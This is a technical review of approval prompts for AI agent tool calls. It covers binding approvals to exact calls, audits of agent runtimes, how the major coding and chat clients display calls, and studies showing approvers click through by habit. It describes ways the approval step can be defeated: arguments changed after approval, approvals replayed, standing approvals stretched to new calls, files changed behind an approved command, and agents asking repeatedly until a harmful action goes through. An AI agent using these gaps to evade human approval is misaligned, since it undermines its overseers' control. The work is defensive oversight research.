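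Even an agent that controls the machine it runs on can't produce the signature if the passkey is on the user's phone. Anyone with the public key can also check the signature later, for example in a dispute over who approved a payment. With a code based on a shared secret, anyone who can check it could also have created it. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), also an individual draft, describes receipts that outsiders can verify offline, each showing that an authorized person approved a specific action exactly once.

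The main weakness is that the device signs the challenge without displaying it. The approver reads the card on a web page and then sees a standard passkey request, which shows neither the file nor the folder. If the page showed the card for one call but sent the device the challenge for another, the device would still sign. The principle "what you see is what you sign" therefore depends on the web page, whereas a hardware wallet both displays and signs the payment.

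The challenge also has to be unambiguous, so ASU writes its parts as separate fields of a canonical JSON object. If the gateway joined the parts together instead, identifier `12` with number `345` would give the same text as identifier `123` with number `45`.

### Running the call once

ASU changes the approval's status from "approved" to "used" in one indivisible step, so two requests that arrive together can't both run the call. If the gateway crashes just after that step, the approval is used up but the upload may not have happened. It's probably fine to ask Ana again and repeat an upload that overwrites the same file. Before repeating a payment, the gateway should check with the bank whether the first attempt went through.

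In another mode, ASU gives the agent a short-lived signed token containing *h*, an expiry time, a one-time identifier and the token's intended recipient. The server that receives the call checks the token itself and accepts it only once. This protects the call for longer, but it requires a server that can verify the tokens.

In tests on a laptop, the gateway typically took only 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, not counting network delays or the approver's reading time.

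### Six ways to tie an approval to a call

**A digest check inside the client** is the simplest option. The client computes *h* when it opens the prompt and again just before it sends the call. AegisAgent takes a similar approach and refuses to run an action that someone has edited or whose approval has expired. The second computation has to come after every program that might change the call, or it would miss the change of folder at midnight. The check also has to cover every place where users can approve calls. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a decision record from a content management system, notes that the system's check had protected approvals on one screen but not on another. The check catches accidents and stale data but can't protect against a program that can alter the client.

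**ADR 0030** is a decision record in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project for controlling agents while they run. Its design computes a digest of the whole action, allows one execution per approval, and refuses the action if a check fails. It also bars a language model from filling the role of a human approver. Kodathala and colleagues tested the implementation and called it the strongest outside design of those they examined. It refused actions that were changed after approval and attempts to use an approval twice. The implementation writes fractional numbers in Python's style instead of following RFC 8785, so a verifier in another language would compute different digests for three of their five sample numbers. The mismatch would cause needless refusals but would not let a wrong action run. ADR 0030 leaves the display to the application that uses it.

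**SUDP**, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, also removes the agent's ability to act without approval. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SUDP* that in most systems an agent receives an access token it can reuse for other purposes. Under SUDP, the agent only proposes an operation. The approver signs the operation's digest together with a one-time value, and a separate program, the custodian, uses the token and returns the result.

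The approver's device also supplies the key that unlocks the stored token, so the custodian can't use the token without an approval, as long as it discards the unlocked copy afterwards. In the upload example, the agent couldn't bypass the prompt by contacting `files.example.net` with a shell command, because it would have no login. Other kinds of effect binding work only if every call has to pass through the check. SUDP doesn't help with calls that need no secret, such as deleting a local file. Yu and colleagues conclude that SUDP meets six of their seven security properties. The seventh, protecting a secret in the custodian's memory, requires special hardware.

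Under the **Agent Payments Protocol** (AP2), a shopping agent assembles a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money, and obtains signatures on both through a "Trusted Surface". Ordinary code must validate the mandates, even if a participant in the purchase uses a language model. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry these mandates, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's authorization, so the buyer's side signs the same terms that the merchant signed.

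AP2 also has closed mandates, which authorize one finished checkout, and open mandates, which state the user's limits in advance. According to a guide to the protocol by the vendor Eco, an agent shopping under an open mandate can sign the closed mandate with its own key, and the other parties check the purchase against the user's limits. In that case, the user has approved a range of purchases rather than the particular one.

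AP2's rules enforced every binding that Kodathala and colleagues tested. But AP2's sample display shows the merchant's name, while the mandate binds the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval card for agents that operate a web browser. The browser reads the pending action from the form on the page and draws the card in its own interface, where the web page can't change it. When the form is sent, the browser compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if they differ. Elsewhere, the paper adds the type of action and the destination site to that comparison. Neither list includes the text of a message, so it could presumably change after approval. Developers who copy this method also have to compare amounts carefully, because comparing only the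 digits would treat $20.00 and $2,000 as equal.

Irshad and colleagues report that harmful actions went through in 78% of trials without a prompt, in 72% with a prompt based on the button's label, and in none with their card. With the card, agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without a prompt. However, the approver was a program that refused every card with a high-risk warning, so the result shows that the browser blocked or flagged every harmful action in the test, but not that a person would have refused the flagged ones.

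**ASU** binds the normalized call and has the approver sign on a phone, as described above.

| Design | What the approval binds | Who signs | Who draws the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside the client | Whatever the client puts in the digest | Nobody | The client |
| ADR 0030 | The whole action | Nobody | The application that uses it |
| SUDP | One operation that uses a secret | The approver | The approver's device |
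| AP2, closed mandate | One finished checkout | The user, or the agent within the user's limits | A trusted surface, when the user signs |
| Verifiable Action Card | At least the recipient and amount | Nobody | The browser's own interface |
| ASU | The whole normalized call | The approver | The gateway's page on the approver's phone |

For an agent on one person's laptop, the check inside the client is probably enough to prevent accidental changes, and it takes little work to add. A signature is worth adding when the agent's machine may be compromised, or when a bank, an auditor or another company needs proof of the approval.

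### What ten agent runtimes do

In an audit published in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested whether existing software for building agents runs the call that the approver saw. They examined ten runtimes and reported on two of them twice, because each had two ways of asking a person. Of the resulting twelve rows, they could measure binding in eight:

| Result | Approval mechanism |
|---|---|
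| Bound the call | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval of code, the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK |
| Partly bound it | Google ADK |
| Did not bind it | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before tool calls |

OpenAI's software ties each call's identifier to one canonical set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ. AutoGen runs exactly the code that the approver saw. The Model Context Protocol's software keeps the arguments on the server while the user answers, so the client can't alter them, though the text of an elicitation (the server's request for user input) may still describe them wrongly. Google's software resisted changes made through its normal interface but not those made through its stored session data. In the four systems that failed, another component could change the arguments between approval and execution.

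Most of the runtimes also had trouble limiting an approval to one use. In five rows, an approval worked only once during a normal run but worked again if someone restored an earlier state of that run.

How much these gaps matter depends on where the agent runs. On a personal laptop, a program that can edit a paused run could probably do the same damage directly. On a company server, several services may share the stored data, so a change by one can affect a call that someone approved in another. Developers can close several gaps by storing the approved call with a one-time number and allowing only a trusted service to resume it. The audit covered each runtime's documented default, so it doesn't show how many finished products have the problem. It didn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

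### What the ASU tests and proof establish

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. In four of the scenarios, something changed after approval: the arguments were different, the same approval was used a second time, a standing approval was applied to a new recipient, or a path came to point to a different file. When the approval covered only the run or session, the wrong action went ahead every time in all four. With ASU, the wrong action never went ahead when the approver checked the card's main fields. The researchers expected this, since an approval tied to one call can't authorize another.

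Binding an approval to the exact call does little against an agent that keeps asking. When a simulated approver received repeated requests for a harmful action, the action went through 45 to 60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests.

Using a phone made no measurable difference in the tests. The researchers compared ASU with the same card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and in every test based on AgentDojo. The other three differed only because the version without a phone didn't offer standing approvals. But no test tampered with the screen of the agent's machine, so the phone had no such attack to prevent. The case for using a phone rests on the proof and the need for a verifiable record. It is unknown whether people read more carefully on a separate device.

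The proof uses Tamarin, a program that checks a protocol against an attacker who can send and read messages in any number of sessions. Tamarin confirmed that if a call runs, the approver previously approved that exact call, as long as three assumptions hold:

- The approver decides from the card's trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey.
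- The page that requests the signature shows the card that belongs to the challenge.

When the researchers removed any one of these three, Tamarin found a way for the guarantee to fail. The rule that each approval runs at most once holds without any of them. The proof also assumes that different calls produce different cards.

Two of the assumptions are about the display, so the cryptography can't make up for a bad approval card. The assumption about the explanation is the hardest to ensure because it depends on the approver's behavior. Developers can at least restrict who registers a passkey and control the page that requests the signature.

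### Standing approvals

A standing approval, such as one given by clicking a button labeled "allow similar", lets later calls run without a prompt. The approver agrees to a set of calls, most of which nobody has seen yet.

ASU limits which calls a standing approval covers. The gateway builds the approval from the call on the card, and every argument must stay the same unless the approval explicitly lets it vary within a limit. Only amounts and free text can vary, so recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses are always fixed. The approval also has a maximum number of uses, a total spending limit and an expiry time, and it applies to one tool in one session. The challenge includes the standing approval's digest, so the approver signs these limits along with the call.

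For the upload, the offer could look like this:

```
Also allow up to 5 similar uploads until 18:00?
  Must stay the same   file, host, folder, overwrite setting
  May change           note, up to 200 characters
```

An approver can check these limits, but they may not be very useful, because someone who uploads a different file every day would still see a prompt every day. Even the small amount of freedom they allow carries some risk, because 200 characters is enough for a password.

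In the ASU tests, the effect of a standing approval depended on the approver. When the simulated approver checked the main fields, a standing approval reduced the share of messages sent to a wrong recipient from 20% to zero. When the simulated approver often approved without reading, it raised that share from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later messages. Approvers who are tired of prompts are the most likely to click "allow similar", so that button should probably never be the default.

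According to Kodathala and colleagues, a total spending limit in an AP2 open mandate works only if the developer's software records earlier purchases and adds them up. If the software checked each purchase separately, an agent with a €100 budget could spend €60 twice.

### When something behind the call changes

The upload call names a file but doesn't contain its data. If another program adds customer names to `reports/q3.csv` while the prompt is open, the arguments and *h* stay the same. The gateway can prevent this by including a digest of the file's contents in the normalized call. It then has to upload the exact bytes it hashed, preferably from its own copy.

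Commands are harder to handle because the file a command runs can depend on many others. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* describes a short deployment file that runs Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services from a folder of configuration files. Those configuration files define the permissions Terraform grants, so someone can change the permissions without touching the file the reviewer approved.

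The study, also from October 2026, examined 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) in 20 public software projects. Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the approved run would read. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file did not change. These were ordinary edits by developers, and they occurred in 15 of the 20 projects.

The researchers chose projects in which the approved file leads to others, so the figure doesn't apply to approvals in general. One project accounted for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. The count includes any change to a file's bytes, even a corrected comment. The problem is common in projects like these, but the study doesn't show how many edits would have changed an approver's decision.

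For a standing approval, the researchers' counts show what each kind of binding would cost:

| What the approval binds | Commits that trigger a new prompt | Relevant commits missed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every project file the run reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole project | 5,251 | 0 |

Tying an approval to the contents of every file the run reads would mean a new prompt after about one commit in ten. If the run happens soon after the approval, it's simpler to approve one commit and run exactly that version of the project. A standing approval can't work that way, because the next commit would end it. According to the study, the standing rules in Claude Code and Codex match a command's text and aren't tied to the contents of any file.

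The hard part is knowing which files the digest should cover. The researchers asked Codex and Claude Code to choose the files and compute a digest. The digest was correct in 61 of 62 records, and 59 covered every file on the researchers' own list. But in 16 attempts at the same Terraform deployment, the two agents chose five different sets of files, and two attempts included none of the 42 Terraform files. The researchers also had trouble choosing files, and changed 22 of the 30 draft lists they checked.

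One recommendation is for the software enforcing the approval to compute the digest itself and treat the agent's list of files as a suggestion. The software can get a more reliable list from the tool's record of what it reads or from a list the project maintains. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that contains the configuration and carry out that plan later. The software can also include whole folders, which is easier but leads to extra prompts and can miss a file stored elsewhere.

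None of these methods covers everything outside the project, such as libraries that a run downloads, the current state of a cloud service, or the server behind a tool. An update to the `office-files` server could make uploaded files public without changing the arguments of an `upload_file` call. If a server runs on the user's computer, the client can include a digest of the server's program in the normalized call and ask for approval again after an update. The client can't inspect the program at `files.example.net`, so Ana's approval can determine what the call sends there but not what that host does with the file.

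## How major chat and coding clients display tool calls

Widely used clients follow only a few of these display rules. They generally show a shell command as written, but some hide the arguments of other tools until the user clicks, and their documentation barely covers decoding, long values or destinations. Users also see fewer prompts than at the start of 2026, because rules and reviewer models now decide many calls without user input.

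### How often anyone sees a prompt

In the broadest count, Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 could ask for approval while the agent was working. Sixteen let users set limits beforehand, such as which folders the agent may touch, and 14 let users write rules about what it may do. The average system had just over two of these three features. The survey did not measure how often systems asked for approval, so one that asks before every command counts the same as one that rarely asks.

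Users remove many prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can start any other program. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users who had given the agent a way to run anything without a prompt could be about 48% or about 24%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all prompts.

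Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews calls in the user's place, then replaced most of the remaining prompts in Claude Code. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those three plans the following week. By November 24, according to the company, it was the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider in Claude Code 2.1.283 and later. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do scripted runs with no mode set. Nobody is there to answer prompts in a scripted run, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it.

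Auto mode still shows some approval prompts. A user's own "ask" rules trigger them, and Anthropic lists a few calls that always need a person's approval, such as deleting certain critical folders. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. These prompts are rarer than those under manual approval and more likely to involve something risky, so a poor display probably does more harm, and the person answering may be out of practice.

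On November 6, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise wait at a prompt. Three days later, it exempted calls made by mods, a kind of add-on, from prompts, even where the user's rules require one. Deny rules still apply to these calls.

Other clients still start by asking a person, though each lets some calls through:

- VS Code with Copilot starts with what Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls Manual permissions, as of November 18, 2026. Common read-only commands run without a prompt, and commands such as `rm` need approval. A user can switch to Assisted permissions, in which a model judges each call, or to Allow all.

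- Codex, when used inside VS Code, edits files in the project and runs routine local commands by default. It asks before using the internet or reaching outside the project. The Auto-Review preset sends those questions to a reviewer model.

- Copilot's command-line tool reads files and runs read-only commands freely. According to GitHub, it asks before editing files, running destructive commands or opening web addresses.

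- Vibe, a coding agent from Mistral, approves file edits by default but asks before shell commands. Mistral also offers a mode that classifies each call and asks only about the risky ones.

When its reviewer model does not approve a call, Claude Code blocks the call, and the agent usually tries another approach. VS Code instead passes the call to the user. People who choose Assisted permissions therefore mainly see calls that the model did not approve, and they need to see those calls in full.

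In VS Code, a rule that requires approval doesn't guarantee a prompt. In Copilot sessions, the software can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the user's rules.

### Vendors' reasons for asking less

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it called its old default safe but too restrictive for long tasks. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the old default prompted users for every file write and shell command, which made it impractical to start a large task and walk away. By August, Anthropic also argued that prompts protected people less than they seemed to. Users approved 97% of them, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking by reflex. It also cited a test in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

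The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careful reader would approve harmless commands too, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine ones. It compares the 3% rejection rate with the 39% rate for plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with safety. Still, the comparison suggests that people will read and push back when the text is about their task and the decision seems to be theirs.

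Anthropic also reports that, at companies that adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The benefit is plausible, but the people who chose auto mode may be those who already delegate a lot of work to agents.

These are all reasons for showing fewer prompts. Vendors have published much less about why a prompt should leave out details. VS Code collapses the details of tool calls in the conversation by default. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* describes settings for grouping them but doesn't explain the default, which is presumably meant to keep long conversations readable. That makes sense for calls that have already run, but less for one that is waiting for a decision.

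### The clients compared

"Not documented" in this table means the cited documentation and user reports don't show whether the feature exists. The dates show when each description applied.

| Client | Arguments | Long values | Decoding | Destination marks | Diffs | Model-written explanation | Editing before approval | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode (October–November 2026) | Shell command shown | Not documented | Not documented | Warns about some symbolic links | Before writing | Agent's description; separate explanation removed in September | Comment only | Checks a file again before writing an edit |
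| VS Code with Copilot (November 2026) | Shell command shown; other inputs behind a click | Not documented | Not documented | Shows the host or path; no warning documented | After writing, with exceptions | Experimental risk level and short note (June) | Not in Copilot sessions | Not documented |
| Codex (October–November 2026) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | After writing, in `Auto` | Not documented | Not documented | Standing rules match a command's text only |
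| Cursor (July 2026; some pages undated) | Shell command shown; one report of a hidden database query | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | After writing, except for configuration files | None, according to a user | Not documented | Not documented |
| Gemini CLI (undated documentation) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Before writing | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
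| ChatGPT, developer mode (late 2025) | Full JSON behind a click | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| OpenClaw (2026) | Shell command shown | Capped | Invisible characters shown as codes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

The Claude apps, Copilot's command-line tool and Windsurf have no row in the table because every cell would read "not documented". Antigravity has no row either, because its only entry would be a user's complaint that its command-line version wrote files without prompting for approval.

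The columns about reading a value correctly have the fewest entries. If the upload call reached any of these clients, the approver would probably see the note in its encoded form, `cTMgdG90YWxz`, if the prompt showed it at all. No client's documentation describes a warning for a first-time recipient or a public destination. The symbolic-link entry for Claude Code refers to the warning mentioned in the July 2026 reports about misleading file paths.

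Vendors are moving in different directions on explaining commands. GitHub (2026) announced an experiment that adds AI-generated risk levels and short safety explanations to terminal prompts in VS Code. Three months later, Anthropic removed its on-demand explanation from Claude Code. An early version of Codex's terminal client had an "Explain this command" option, which sent the command to the same model that ran the agent. Cursor's prompt has no such option, according to the forum request *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. The requester wanted to know what each part of a command does, the order in which the parts run, and what would count as success or failure.

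GitHub's version is the riskiest of these designs, because a hurried approver can rely on a "low risk" label without looking at anything else. It may be better to show only the higher risk levels, since false reassurance can lead to lost files, which is worse than the time wasted on a false alarm.

### Claude Code's prompt for a shell command

Anthropic publishes an example of the terminal prompt, as of October 31, 2026. The agent wants to run a project's tests in Manual mode, and the prompt contains these elements:

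1. The title "Bash command" identifies the tool. Bash is a common shell.
2. A tip tells the user about auto mode.
3. A description reads "Run the test suite". The agent wrote it.
4. The command is `npm test`, shown as it will run.
5. A line states that the command requires approval.
6. Below the question of whether to proceed are four choices. The user can approve once, approve and stop being asked about `npm test *`, approve and switch to auto mode, or refuse.
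7. A footer explains that Esc cancels and Tab lets the user amend the answer.

The command is visible and short enough that the description adds little. The example doesn't show the working folder, which matters because `npm test` runs whatever the project in that folder defines as its tests. It also doesn't mark the description as the agent's own words.

If a tool call comes from a background agent, the dialog also shows which agent, according to Anthropic. This helps when several agents are working at once, because a command that is sensible for one task may be odd for another.

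#### What the second choice allows

The asterisk in `npm test *` stands for any further text, so the rule covers `npm test` with or without options. It also covers the same command behind certain wrappers, such as `timeout 30 npm test`. Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file, so it applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, whereas the equivalent approval for file edits ends with the session. The button shows the pattern but not how long the rule lasts, and a user could easily take "don't ask again" to apply only to that day.

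Claude Code splits joined commands before it saves an approval rule. If the user permanently approves `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` is read-only and needs no approval. A single click can save up to five rules.

The prompt offers a button for lasting approval only when it can show everything the approval would allow. Otherwise, the user can only approve once or write the rule by hand. This is one of the better display rules in any current client because the button covers only what the user has had a chance to read.

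In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval every time it runs the `find` command that deletes old exports. A rule for `find *` doesn't approve a command with `-delete`. A user could normally write a rule for the exact command instead, but `find exports -name '*.csv' -mtime +30 -delete` contains an asterisk, which Claude Code would treat as a wildcard for any text.

An August release of Claude Code corrected a misleading "don't ask again" button. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026), Claude Code had offered the button even for tools that always require a person's approval. It saved the rule but ignored it, so the user saw the same prompt again. The error was on the safe side because Claude Code still asked for approval, but it taught people that the button was unreliable.

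#### Comments and long commands

Pressing Tab on "Yes" or "No" opens a comment field. The agent reads a comment on an approval only after the command has run, so if someone chooses "Yes" and types "but skip the slow tests", the slow tests run anyway. To change the command, the user has to refuse it and explain why.

Before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field for a file edit approved such edits for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. Shift+Tab now closes the field without answering the prompt.

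In Manual mode, Claude Code always asks for approval before running a command over 10,000 characters, because it doesn't analyze commands that long. On an 80-column terminal, such a command fills at least 125 lines, or more than five screens of 24 lines. The documentation doesn't describe how the prompt displays it. Claude Code is right to ask, but the prompt adds little protection if the approver sees only the first screen.

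### VS Code's prompts

Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes a dialog that shows the exact terminal command awaiting approval. The user can allow it once or select "Skip" and tell the agent what to do instead. A menu next to the approval button offers wider approvals.

For other tools, the dialog initially shows the tool's name but hides its inputs until the user expands the details. For the upload call, the approver might therefore see `upload_file` and an "Allow Once" button, but have to click to see the file, the host and the note. Microsoft advises users to expand the details and review the inputs before approving, but the design relies on them to do so every time.

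The menu can limit a lasting approval to what appears in the prompt:

- For a command, the approval covers either the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`, with any arguments after it.

- For a web request, it covers one host. Approving `https://example.com` doesn't approve the unencrypted `http://example.com` or a host such as `sub.example.com`.

- For a file, it covers that file or a folder. Approvals to read and to edit are separate.

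The folder option applies to the nearest folder above the file that is a Git repository, or to the folder that contains the file if there is no repository. A user who approves the folder for `reports/q3.csv` in Ana's project could therefore be approving the whole project. The prompt should print the folder's full path on the button.

Each approval can last for the session, with a label that includes "in this Session", or indefinitely, with a label that includes "Always Allow". These labels show the duration more clearly than Claude Code's "don't ask again".

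Older sessions, which use what Microsoft calls the Local harness, have a further step for web pages. The user first approves contacting the address and then separately approves adding the page's content to the conversation. The first approval protects data that might leave the machine, and the second guards against prompt injection in the page. Separating them is sound because a site can be harmless to contact and still host text from strangers, but it doubles the number of prompts. Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027.

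That removal will also end one way of editing a call. In the Local harness, a user may be able to expand the prompt, change an argument and run the edited call. Some extension tools also allow this. In Copilot sessions, prompts for terminal commands and generic tools are read-only, so to change a call the user has to reject it and ask for a different one.

If one value is wrong, such as the folder in the upload, editing it is quicker than waiting for a new call, which might also differ elsewhere. But the user can mistype, and the agent may continue as though its original call had run unless the client tells it about the change. A client that allows editing should show the final call again, rebuilt from the edited arguments. Read-only prompts avoid these problems, but correcting a mistake requires another call.

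In its April and early May 2026 releases, GitHub (2026) added diffs to the chat, so users can review a file edit without leaving the conversation. For ordinary files, the edit is already on disk when the user reviews it.

### ChatGPT's developer mode

Chat clients serve people who may never have used a terminal, and their prompts cover messages, calendars and documents more often than commands. ChatGPT's developer mode lets users connect outside servers through the Model Context Protocol. In late 2025, OpenAI's guide to this mode described a tool call as a collapsible entry in the conversation that expanded to show the complete JSON of the tool's input and, after the call, its output.

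ChatGPT asked for confirmation before "write" actions by default. It treated every tool as a write tool unless the server marked it as read-only with `readOnlyHint`. The user could approve or refuse the call, and could have ChatGPT remember the answer for that tool for the rest of the conversation.

Complete JSON shows the call accurately, without relying on the agent's description, but it is hard for most people who use a chat app to read. In the upload call, the folder would appear as `finance%2Fq3`, and nothing would separate the host from the rest of the address. The format suits the developers OpenAI built the mode for, but it would be a poor choice for the general public.

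The remembered answer is broader than VS Code's scoped approvals because it applies to the whole tool. Approving `upload_file` for a conversation would also cover uploading a different file to a different host. OpenAI advised users to have their answer remembered only for applications they trusted to make further changes without asking again.

### OpenClaw's card

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its approval card prints invisible characters as visible codes, caps the length of what it shows, and redacts secrets. The other clients' documentation doesn't mention any of these features.

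Redacting, escaping and cutting the text are all useful, but each makes the display differ from the command, so the card has to mark every change. It is better to redact first, then escape, then cut. If the client cut the text before escaping it, escaping could expand a few hundred invisible characters to several times the intended length. If it cut the text before redacting it, part of a secret might remain at the cut and no longer match the pattern used to find it.

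### Measured against the protocol

The Model Context Protocol recommends showing a tool's inputs before the call is sent, but doesn't specify where or how. VS Code and ChatGPT meet this recommendation if inputs that the user must click to see count as shown. A Cursor user reported in July that the prompt didn't let them see a database query, which doesn't meet the recommendation. This is a single report about one version, so the cause may be a bug rather than Cursor's intended design.

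Auto mode follows the protocol less closely. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. Someone watching a session in auto mode can interrupt it but may have no time to read a call before it runs, and if the agent works overnight, nobody is watching. Because the recommendation is a SHOULD and not a requirement, a client can conform to the protocol without showing most calls to anyone beforehand. Anthropic would presumably cite its test results as the reason for departing from the recommendation.

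ChatGPT followed the protocol's defaults for `readOnlyHint`, but relying on the hint let the server control whether the user saw an approval prompt. The protocol permits that only for trusted servers, and in practice ChatGPT treated any server the user had connected as trusted.

Some clients do more than the protocol requires. The protocol has no rule about how far an approval extends, but VS Code limits approvals to a displayed host or path, and Claude Code doesn't offer lasting approvals that it can't show in full. Claude Code also supports a `requiresUserInteraction` mark, which makes it ask before every use of a tool. This mark resembles the `sensitive` flag, which was never added to the specification. For local servers, where the protocol does have a strict display rule, VS Code now shows the exact start command in a consent dialog instead of running it as soon as the user clicks "Install".

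Support for elicitation, in which a server requests input from the user, was still incomplete in late 2026. Until October 31, Claude Code's cloud sessions canceled a server's form without showing it to the user. They now show a card where the user can fill in the form or decline, and since November 3 they have shown a similar card for requests to open a link.

### Binding in products nobody has tested

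The October 2026 audit by Kodathala and colleagues covered ten runtimes for building agents, but not Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. The researchers read OpenClaw's code but didn't run their tests against it. For the most widely used coding clients, evidence about whether the approved call is the one that runs therefore comes mostly from documentation, which is sparse.

Claude Code has one documented safeguard against changes to a call's input after review, and it applies to automated review. In auto mode, Anthropic's servers can review a call before the user's own hooks run. If a hook or a mod then changes the input, the verdict no longer applies to what would run, and Claude Code can deny the call. In some sessions, the denial explains that a hook changed the input after the review. This is close to effect binding, but Anthropic writes only that Claude Code "can" deny the call, so it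 may not always do so.

In Manual mode, hooks run before the prompt opens, so the prompt should already show any changes they make. Anthropic doesn't document a check of the arguments between approval and execution, except for file edits. Microsoft doesn't document one for VS Code either. A company that runs these clients on shared machines, where a missing check would matter most, can test them with a harmless call. While the prompt is open, the tester changes an argument through every route that the company's hooks and extensions use, then approves the call and compares the log with what the prompt showed.

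## Whether better displays lead to better decisions

All the rules for displaying arguments depend on the approver reading the arguments, so a more accurate prompt achieves little if people click "Allow" out of habit. There is strong evidence that people do this, but much less on whether a better display helps, because few studies have varied what approvers see.

### How often people refuse a call

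According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. In an earlier post, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%. Neither approval rate measures how many dangerous calls users let through.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

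The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers review only the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little to the automated check. They would have stopped six more commands, raising the total stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command that late, or whether its timing was random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who read less from the start.

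#### Limits of the tester study

Anthropic didn't vary the display, so the study can't show whether a different prompt would have helped. But most testers approved the command even though Anthropic describes it as clearly dangerous, which suggests that unreadable commands weren't the main problem.

The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. A developer whose own project was at risk might read more carefully or be in more of a hurry. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the catch rate is hard to interpret, because someone who refused everything would score 100%. The company was also arguing for a product it was about to turn on by default.

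Data from real use point the same way. Anthropic checked sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 for seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found them in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model did the grading, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior. He also noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate results on prompt injection. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is only useful advice if people can review a call carefully.

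### Habituation before and after AI agents

The problem is much older than AI agents, and Hossain and colleagues trace it through three earlier studies. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs with little thought if the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. But in a large 2013 field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, which is a reason to keep working on displays.

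People who review code written by agents seem to habituate too. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers approved more of this code over time while writing 28% fewer comments on individual lines. The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper argues that habit is a likelier cause of these changes than justified trust, because someone who had learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument isn't quite convincing, since it is reasonable to check a reliable colleague's work less closely, and the paper concedes that some of the decline may be rational.

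Careful code review doesn't guarantee careful approval of tool calls. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more calls.

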